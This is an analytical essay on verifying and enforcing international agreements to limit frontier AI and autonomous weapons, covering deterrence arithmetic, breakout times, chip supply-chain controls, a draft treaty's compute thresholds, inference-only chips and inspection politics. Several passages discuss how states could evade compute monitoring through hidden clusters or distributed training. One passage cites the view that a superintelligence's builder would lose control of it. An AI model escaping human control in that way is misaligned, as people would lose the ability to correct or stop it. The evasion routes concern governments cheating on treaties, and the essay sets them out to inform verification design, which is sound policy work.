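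A state with nothing to gain from cheating doesn't need to be monitored. Woolf (2011) recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, gave roughly this reason for leaving verification out of the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads. The treaty only recorded cuts that both governments had already announced.

AI is a much harder case, and the penalties for cheating may be small. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) deliberately uses a pessimistic scenario in which the parties can't shut down each other's AI infrastructure and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that expected advanced AI to transform its economy and its army could easily value the gain from cheating at nine times the damage to its reputation.

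A violator might also keep part of its gain after others catch it, by hiding a copy of the model's weights. In the example, a violator that keeps more than a ninth of its gain keeps more than 10, which outweighs the penalty, so even certain detection would not deter it. To restore deterrence, the other parties would have to raise the penalty or catch the violator before it finishes the model.

The weakest part of the system also limits the detection probability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will choose the route on which others are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden training runs in declared data centres but only 40% of those in secret ones, *q* is about 40%. This approximation leaves out differences in cost between the routes, and violators who combine several small violations. Secret routes tend to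 cost more. Woolf notes that a violator may have to build new facilities to hide its work, and may end up less sure that the hidden weapons are any good.

Deterrence can still work with fairly poor detection if the loss from being caught is large enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that agree to hold back their AI development. A country that secretly pushes ahead has limited time to secure its lead. If the others find out within that time, it faces a contested race instead of an easy win. In the paper's worked example, the loss is about twice the size of the gain, so a 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

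At that level of monitoring, however, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. It might cheat because it misjudged the odds, or because a new leader values the gains more than the last one did. A system that catches about one violator in three could therefore be enough to deter governments that weigh the risks, but would usually fail to stop a reckless one.

Stopping the reckless cheater is expensive because monitors would have to discover violations much faster. The example implies that a cheater must stay undetected for about 12 months to succeed, and that monitors take 31 months on average to discover a violation. To cut the success rate of cheating to 5%, they would have to discover violations in four months on average, about eight times as fast. Each country will pay for monitoring only if the agreement still leaves it better off than an open race. If the target is too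 demanding, there may be no agreement that both sides would sign.

### Catching a violation in time

Even guaranteed detection is worth little if it comes too late. The other parties must detect a violation, decide what it means and carry out a response, all within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to get from its first forbidden step to the capability the agreement is supposed to prevent.

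American officials built this idea into their standard for nuclear treaties. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident they could detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond and cancel out the advantage. The Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax. It believed the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained no military edge, and that letting it do so would hurt the United States politically. The administration replaced the standard with "effective verification", which also covered violations that called only for a political response.

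The two standards were very similar in practice, according to Woolf. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by claiming "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some sign of any militarily meaningful deployment.

A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows that a clear violation can matter little. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they couldn't help to guide interceptors. The Soviet Union put this one inland because it was convenient. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the radar was unsuited to guiding interceptors, and that the United States didn't need to do anything to offset it. The Americans raised the matter in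 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. The six-year dispute did little military harm because the violation wasn't going to cause a disaster in that time.

Krass thought that detecting significant violations in time was the only standard that could keep a verification system working. In the conclusion of his book, published by SIPRI, he warned that a system designed to guarantee detection would collect so many ambiguous signs that it would destroy the confidence it was supposed to build. He also tied the standard to the belief that small changes in an already enormous nuclear stockpile make no difference. A hidden missile matters little to a country that faces thousands of declared ones, but it is much less clear that a hidden AI model would matter as little.

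The breakout time for AI depends heavily on where the violator starts. Finke reports that the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre is around four months, and that the shortest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Suppose a state secretly builds such a site in 12 months and then trains a model for one more. If other governments notice the construction after six months and take three more to agree that it is a violation, they have four months left to stop it before training ends.

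Now suppose the state already has a hundred thousand chips in an inspected data centre and expels the inspectors. Everyone would know at once that something was wrong, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take only 29 days, so they would have about four weeks to decide and respond.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say they think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned AI chips and the factories that make them. They choose instead to let the chips keep running under supervision, accepting a shorter breakout time to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Their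 proposal therefore depends heavily on governments reacting quickly.

Planning for the response lags behind planning for detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detection and leaves the response open. The response can be slow. If it is to leave the agreement and resume development, the notice period for withdrawal adds to the delay. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, so that the parties could still stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips and was starting to build. A government may also never respond. Woolf recalls that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected Washington to detect Soviet cheating and do nothing, in which case faster detection wouldn't have helped.

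### What this means for the different kinds of AI limits

A limit on autonomous weapons would do badly on all three calculations if it were meant to prevent every violation. Many states can build such weapons, so N is large. An army that is losing a war has a lot to gain from them. Its commanders could make remotely piloted drones autonomous with a software update, and no foreign government could detect the change, decide and respond before the first strike.

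But one such strike rarely decides a war, and the other army can often update its own drones just as quickly. If the aim is instead to prevent widespread and lasting use, investigators have months to gather evidence from many attacks and don't need to catch every one.

Few states have the chips for large training runs today, so N is small. The potential gain is very large, and the breakout time ranges from weeks to more than a year. How hard inspectors must look depends on where the parties set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* treats sites equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as detectable. A site of that size would need 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives inspectors a fair chance of finding it before the run ends.

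Scher and colleagues want to prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the same site would reach in about three days. This helps explain why they would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach that limit. Lowering the limit a hundredfold means finding sites a hundred times smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, which didn't establish how small a site could be and still be found.

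Limits on access to existing models leave the least room for violations, because once copies of the weights spread, no response can retrieve them all. Enforcement therefore has to rely almost entirely on prevention. If twenty places hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% a year. Meta tried to restrict who could use its model LLaMA, but it leaked onto the internet forum 4chan.

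### Is partial compliance worth having?

Lamberth and Scharre see success in arms control as a matter of degree. They argue that most agreements fall between complete success and failure, and that even a partly successful one can improve stability and spare civilians and soldiers. They count the Chemical Weapons Convention among the most effective despite its violators. They write mainly about the military use of AI, and their argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons. If a treaty cut the number of unlawful autonomous attacks from 1,000 a year to 200, it would spare the people whom the other 800 would have hit, even though 200 attacks still took place.

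This reasoning assumes that harm grows roughly in step with the number of violations, and that the remaining violations don't destroy everyone else's restraint. Lamberth and Scharre's own evidence on retaliation counts against the second assumption. Two warring armies may not stay at 200 attacks for long. Partial compliance is probably more stable among states that aren't fighting each other, since one country's misconduct in a distant war gives the others less reason to copy it.

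Scher and colleagues are concerned with a very different harm, human extinction. They believe it could follow if anyone built superintelligence with current methods, because the builder would probably lose control of it. On that view, the danger is the same whoever the violator is and however many others comply. They therefore want enforcement everywhere, and estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only until the next competitor caught up, probably a couple of years later.

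The number of chips that escape monitoring is a better measure of compliance than the share that do, because even a small share can be enough chips for a large training run. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors monitored 99% of them, the other 200,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

Their conclusion holds only if superintelligence is achievable with methods a violator could use, its builder couldn't control it, and the violator could finish before anyone stopped it. Experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while the rest put it lower. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. A government that dismissed the risk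 of extinction might still want near-total compliance, because a rival that managed to control such a system could dominate everyone else.

The more practical objection is that a small violator couldn't get near the feared capability. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on computing power could work even if they were somewhat "leaky", because evaders would still need a great many chips. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Under the stricter limit of 10²⁴, a violator who went slightly over would probably produce a model weaker than some already public. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about four times the computation allowed by that limit to train.

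This is a good objection for now, but it gets weaker every year that research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it would fall 81-fold in four years, and the smuggler's 1,000 chips could do in about five weeks what had previously taken eight years. A single discovery can speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold. Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge the same weakness, noting that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

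Scher and colleagues would therefore limit chips and also restrict research into better training methods. If the research restrictions held, the parties could safely overlook small violations for a long time. Otherwise, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for ever smaller sites, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

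The objection therefore narrows the target for training limits to violations large enough to produce the feared system. The parties need to catch every one of these before the system is finished, and they can tolerate smaller violations only as long as those stay too small to produce it.

An agreement that fell short of this could still be useful because it would buy time. Scher and colleagues want a much longer pause, but they accept that even about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They also admit that a covert project could defeat their agreement. World leaders might then have to choose between tolerating the danger of a secret project and leaving the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

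## Choosing what to control

An AI agreement has to limit something that inspectors can find and count, even if the parties are more worried about something else. The 1963 nuclear test ban involved the same compromise. It prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scher and colleagues note that it left underground tests legal because they were hard to detect. The nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades.

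A good object of control meets four conditions, and nothing in AI meets all of them. The object should be scarce, so that inspectors have little to watch, and hard to hide. It should have few civilian uses, so that limiting it sacrifices little. And the other parties should be able to reverse the damage if someone breaks the limit.

| Object | Scarcity | Visibility | Civilian use | Can others undo a breach? |
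| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip factories and their machines | A handful of suppliers | High | Also make chips for phones and computers | Mostly, by halting production |
| AI chips | Millions, at roughly $30,000 each | Low once sold | Run existing AI services | Yes, if they find the chips |
| Large data centres | Few | High from outside, but their use is hidden | Extensive | Yes, by switching them off |
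| Training runs | Large ones need thousands of chips | Low without access to the site | Many are harmless | Only before the weights spread |
| Model weights | None, since copying is nearly free | Almost none | Extensive | No |
| Research | Thousands of skilled people | Low | Overlaps with ordinary computer science | No, people can't unlearn a method |
| Autonomous weapons | Many makers | The hardware is visible, the software isn't | Share parts with hobby drones | They can remove the weapon but not undo a strike |

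The last column matters most when an agreement is meant to stop a dangerous system from ever existing. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates how hard each kind of loss would be to reverse. It rates losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse, and the release of AI models that can act autonomously as almost impossible. This favours controls early in the process, when governments can still shut a factory, because they can't recall a model's files after release.

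### The chip supply chain

Each stage of making an AI chip can be done by very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. A factory then prints the logic chip, the part that does the arithmetic, on a disc of silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them.

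To print such fine patterns, the factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML can build them, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to deliver, according to *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday. A $400 million machine sale is also much easier to trace than a $40,000 chip sale, as the forum post *AI breakout time* points out.

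The logic chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. A packaging plant then joins the logic chip and the memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative at a comparable scale.

Governments could intervene at any of these stages, but the side effects would differ a lot. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, according to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video. Closing the most advanced logic factories would therefore affect many other products, including phones, while limits on high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would affect almost nothing but AI.

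A secret supply chain for AI chips looks infeasible for now. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build covertly today. China has come closest to making the whole supply chain domestic. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad, the statistician William Fithian told the science magazine Nautilus. Scher and colleagues note that China already produces some notable AI chips. Secret production could become feasible if someone invented a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, a possibility that *The Closing Window* calls speculative.

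Taiwan's position is awkward because it makes most of the chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Controlling production does not cover chips that customers already have. These are considerably harder to track, as *The Closing Window* acknowledges, so an agreement would also need a census of them. The problem should shrink with time because most owners replace AI chips after a few years, although old chips can still train models.

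The number of chips that factories keep making also matters. Suppose two countries stop developing AI but keep adding chips to their inspected data centres. A country that later breaks the agreement will have far more computing power than it had at the start. In the worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need less than six, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed. In the model, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain once the catch-up time falls below about seven months, which happens 19 months into the pause.

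Those dates depend on invented payoffs and assumed growth rates, so they are a poor guide to how long a real pause would last. But the mechanism is convincing, and it is a good reason to limit the number of new chips as well as track them. Scher and colleagues would allow such a cap, set high enough to replace ageing chips and permit modest growth.

### The limits in one proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues' proposal of November 2025 is a useful example because it contains a full draft treaty with numbers. It would limit the arithmetic in a training run:

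- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs prior approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many are public. An agreement could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large improvements to them.

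The draft would also require owners to move any cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and inspecting the finished model would be too late. They therefore propose limits on training computation, which they call guesses and set low to leave a margin for error.

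The two limits are meant to work together. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁵. To reach 10²⁴ they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume a more efficient violator and estimate two years. Their violator uses less precise numbers, which double the chip's speed, and achieves 50% of the maximum. By either estimate, an owner of 16 undeclared chips would need years to break the ban.

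Frontier developers use far more computing power. A hundred thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, or 5 × 10²⁶ in about 145 days. Fithian says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months. If those chips were no faster than H100s, the run used about 500 times as many operations as the proposed limit allows.

The same data centre would pass 10²⁴ operations in seven hours. Inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss a run that short, so the low limit works only with continuous supervision of chip use at large sites. Outside those sites, inspectors would have to find the clusters first. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that clusters of 10,000 chips could be found, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. They think finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult, so by their estimate the 16-chip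 rule would be hard to enforce.

### Better algorithms and scattered sites

Better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed limit on computation, but the rate is uncertain. The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was five to 14 months, or a gain of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The estimate for image recognition that Lamberth and Scharre cite is well inside that range.

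The uncertainty has large consequences because the gains compound. The table shows what would happen if each rate continued under a fixed limit of 10²⁴.

| Yearly gain | Time for 16 chips to match today's 10²⁴ run, after five years of gains | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 5 × 10²⁶ run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 times | 3 months | 10.6 |
| 3 times | 1 week | 5.7 |
| 5.3 times | 10 hours | 3.7 |

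At the middle rate, within six years a developer could legally train a model as good as one that needs a hundred thousand chips today. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because researchers test new methods by training models, and the agreement would limit the size of those tests.

The draft lets its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, subject to approval within 30 days. It also restricts research on more efficient training and the design of better chips, to slow the erosion itself.

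Restricting research has one practical advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments would at least know whom to watch. But it is the most intrusive of the controls, and an idea leaves much less evidence than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one way to cheat: a country could develop a new method on a small secret cluster, then use it for a large run at a monitored site. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by allowing only approved methods in monitored runs, but that wouldn't help if the large run were also secret.

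AI models that can do research themselves make this worse. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident that none was doing forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that the problem would grow with every delay.

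A violator might also spread one training run over many small sites. This used to be impractical. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next training step can begin. That requires much faster connections than the ordinary internet provides. But researchers have developed methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites, so the sites need to exchange far less data.

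If these methods worked without loss, five sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year, for about $2.5 million in chips. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take nearly 2,500 such sites and about 40,000 chips. Scattering chips across small sites therefore makes it fairly easy to exceed the proposed limit slightly, but a secret frontier project would still have to buy and hide tens of thousands of them.

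The draft treaty treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so scattering them would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find them. It also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes to make scattered training harder. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site under the limit could hold a model of about 80 billion weights. Frontier models are generally much larger, but a violator could split a model between sites or find a method that uses less memory. According to *The Closing Window*, governments would find it difficult to restore their control once distributed training had weakened it.

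### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes ending production of general-purpose AI chips rather than monitoring their use. New chips would run approved models but would be practically useless for training new ones. The researchers call this a hardwired pause and think it could last ten years.

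The proposal relies on a difference between running and training a model. Running a model passes data through its weights without changing them. Training also requires chips to work backwards from each error to calculate how much each weight contributed, adjust the weights, and share the changes with other chips. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, a co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also make the chips block any model that hadn't passed safety tests.

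The most extreme design builds one model's weights permanently into the silicon. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has made such a chip, the HC1, for a small model from Meta with eight billion weights. Taalas claims the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as one of Nvidia's chips, but no independent tests had appeared when AI Central's *Hardwired* described it. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If the design worked for large models, governments could restrict both technologies and still let the AI industry grow, and inspectors could identify many forbidden chips by their components.

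The design may be hard to scale up, since the HC1 is already about as large as a single chip can be. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 such chips. Customers also have little reason to buy a chip that can run only one model when a better model appears every few months. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect a pause to remove this objection, because the approved models would stay current for years.

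At the start of the pause, factories would switch to the new chips while governments registered the old ones and checked that nobody was training on them. As the new chips became plentiful, owners would retire the old ones. After that, a country that left the agreement would need to restart production of training chips before it could build a frontier model. This would also largely solve the problem described in *Agreements Have a Clock*, because new data centres would add little to anyone's ability to train.

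A simpler alternative is to restrict how companies use their existing hardware. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use all their compute for running models rather than training them. This could happen much sooner, since nobody would have to design a chip. But companies would keep their training hardware and could resume training as soon as the rule lapsed.

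The hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can confirm that the other has. The paper doesn't cover a pause that one superpower imposes on the other. Fithian thinks the chip suppliers could slow the unwilling country down a lot, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one.

It also assumes that only very large violations matter. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that inspectors might never find someone training a small model on a single computer. They argue that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the violator would have to convince everyone those chips were doing something else. Fithian adds that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI.

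That is persuasive for the first few years, but over ten years, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would reduce the computation needed for a given model about 59,000-fold. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would shrink to less than 10²², which 16 hidden H100s could finish in about two weeks. At the slowest rate in the table, the run would still take 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 40 days on a thousand hidden chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A ten-year pause therefore probably needs either very slow algorithmic progress or the research restrictions that its supporters might hope to avoid.

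The new inference-only chips might also be useful for developing AI. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many problems and then adjusting its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Inference-only chips could produce the attempts, while a smaller number of hidden training chips adjusted the weights. Even the HC1 accepts adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and someone could train these elsewhere.

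Developers can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that the shift toward this method may be undermining assumptions behind earlier plans to govern AI. A hardwired pause would make models cheaper to run, so existing models could achieve more even while the pause prevented new ones. How much this matters depends on which models the parties approve.

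Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that a pause might collapse if the census missed too many existing chips or if leaders lost patience, and that companies owning the approved models could become protected monopolies unless governments regulated them. They accept that AI would advance more slowly, since that is the purpose of the pause, but suggest international "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training chips openly. These preserves would allow some useful research to continue, but they would also require keeping some of the forbidden hardware.

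The plan's main advantage is that governments could do much of the enforcement at a few factories instead of in every data centre. But gaining that advantage in full would take years, because the old chips have to go out of use first. Fithian admits that the tools for checking those chips are still in development.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

Controls on chips don't help much with autonomous weapons. A drone can recognise a vehicle with a small processor like those in phones, and no government will ration phone chips. The parties to an agreement would have to limit the weapons themselves or how armies use them.

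Suppose an armed drone has a camera, a processor and a radio link to an operator. Its software finds a tank in the camera image and marks it on the operator's screen. The drone waits until the operator approves the strike and then steers itself into the target. A programmer only has to remove the approval step to make this drone autonomous, and an army could send the change to thousands of drones overnight.

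Armies have a good reason to develop most of this software even if they intend to keep a human in charge. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last seconds of an attack, so it helps if the drone can follow a target the operator has already chosen. A ban on software that can recognise and follow targets would therefore prohibit many supervised weapons too.

Arms control has dealt with look-alike weapons before by banning the whole class. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered ground-launched missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads, so inspectors didn't need to find out which kind a missile carried. A ban on all armed drones of a certain type would likewise be easier to check, but it would take away weapons that armies now depend on, and soldiers could still attach explosives to civilian drones.

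A narrower option is to regulate physical features. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons that release fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided each one weighs more than four kilograms and meets several other conditions. An agreement on autonomous weapons could similarly limit the size of the explosive or the weapon's flight time. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can't strike anything more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, but one that circles for nine hours could meet targets nobody anticipated at launch.

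The parties could also require a separate circuit that arms the explosive only after receiving a coded signal from the operator. Removing the wait from the software would then not be enough, and someone would have to alter every drone by hand. Inspectors could examine a sample of stored weapons for the circuit. But they couldn't be sure a person was sending the signal, since an army could program a computer at the operator's end to approve every request.

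Limits on use avoid the need to inspect software in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and incoming missiles. It would also limit how long and over how large an area they operate, and keep them away from civilians. Ships could still shoot down missiles automatically, which they have to do faster than a person can react, but an army couldn't send autonomous drones into a town to hunt for soldiers.

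A limit on how many weapons one person may supervise would help make such rules meaningful. If five operators control 500 drones that all strike within ten minutes, each operator has an average of six seconds to judge each target. Nobody could exercise much control at that speed, even if a human formally approved every strike. Other governments might be able to estimate the number of drones from video and radar, but they would still need to find out how many operators there were.

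## Getting states to accept inspection and stay in the agreement

Inspectors counting an army's drone operators would learn how few there are, where they work and what equipment they use, so the army might turn the inspectors away even if it was keeping to every rule.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. They note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that arms races are expensive, and that two rivals could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't agree, by letting inspectors in, so it must have some reason to keep them out.

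### When an honest state refuses inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal between them must be transparent enough that arming in secret isn't worthwhile. It must also be secure, meaning the monitoring state doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

If future gains count the same as present ones, the transparency requirement is roughly

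[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

In each period, a cheater spends *k* trying to get a new weapon. It succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth *G*. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Success or detection ends the deal, and the cheater then loses its reward for complying, which is worth at most *S*.

Suppose λ is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20. An attempt to cheat has an expected gain of 10 − 2 = 8, so deterring it requires at least a 40% chance that the cheater loses the reward, which means τ must be at least one third. If satellites and spies can detect that share of attempts on their own, the states can make a deal without inspectors. If they would detect only 20%, the state has to admit inspectors.

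If the watcher would start to exploit what it learned once access pushed τ above one half, any level of access that puts τ between one third and one half would work. But if the sites contain so many other secrets that the safe maximum for τ is one quarter, no level of access satisfies both sides, and they keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that the deal itself doesn't change the balance of power. An AI agreement might change it if the leading country stopped and the others used the time to catch up.

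The history fits fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dock. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of its navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on British protection.

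Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that guarded him. That office had hidden the programmes too, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had weapons.

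The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but their theory doesn't necessarily explain all of those races. Much of their evidence is what officials said about inspections, and a government that wants to arm anyway can use spying as an excuse. The danger from inspections can also be partly imaginary. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed missile inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. That conclusion and a narrower American inspection plan helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible.

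### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because of a dispute about inspections. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States had wanted between 12 and 20 visits a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

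In late 1962 a misunderstanding briefly made agreement look close. After the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, the Soviet side thought Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. President Kennedy corrected the figure in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. He conceded that a suspicious tremor might happen next to a secret military installation, but said only that the two sides could surely work something out.

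The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections in February 1963, according to a chronology in Time. In April, the United States and Britain reportedly suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper story in Papers Past. That left the two sides little more than one inspection a year apart.

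On 15 July Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. He said an American promise not to spy was like a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The negotiators turned to the narrower ban, which needed no inspections, and finished it in ten days.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both three and seven political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could tolerate. Neither number was a technical threshold. Suppose instruments picked up 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right one with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. Good seismic evidence would improve both figures, but each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

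### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could use the same information to work out how quickly the inspected country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military or intelligence work.

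Inspectors might also learn how a company trains its models, which is a commercial secret with military value. If a company's methods cut the computation needed for a model by two thirds, a rival that copied them could train three times as many such models on its own chips.

Inspecting some limits would expose fewer secrets than inspecting others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which happens in a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which could happen at many military bases. The first ban is much easier to inspect without exposing other secrets. By the same reasoning, governments should find it easier to let inspectors into chip factories than to let them examine what the chips are computing, although factories also have valuable trade secrets.

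Governments might also ask to exempt their military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. An exemption is riskier for AI because an exempt building could host an entire forbidden training run. The parties would have to keep the number of chips in exempt sites too low for such a run.

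An international inspectorate could in principle tell each side only whether the other was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq gives them a reason not to. Inspections would also expose more of what China keeps secret than of what the United States does. During the Cold War, the United States thought the Soviet Union could already learn a great deal from America's open society, so it pushed for inspections, while Moscow, which had more secrets to lose, resisted. China might resist for the same reason, since less is public about its military and economy than about those of the United States.

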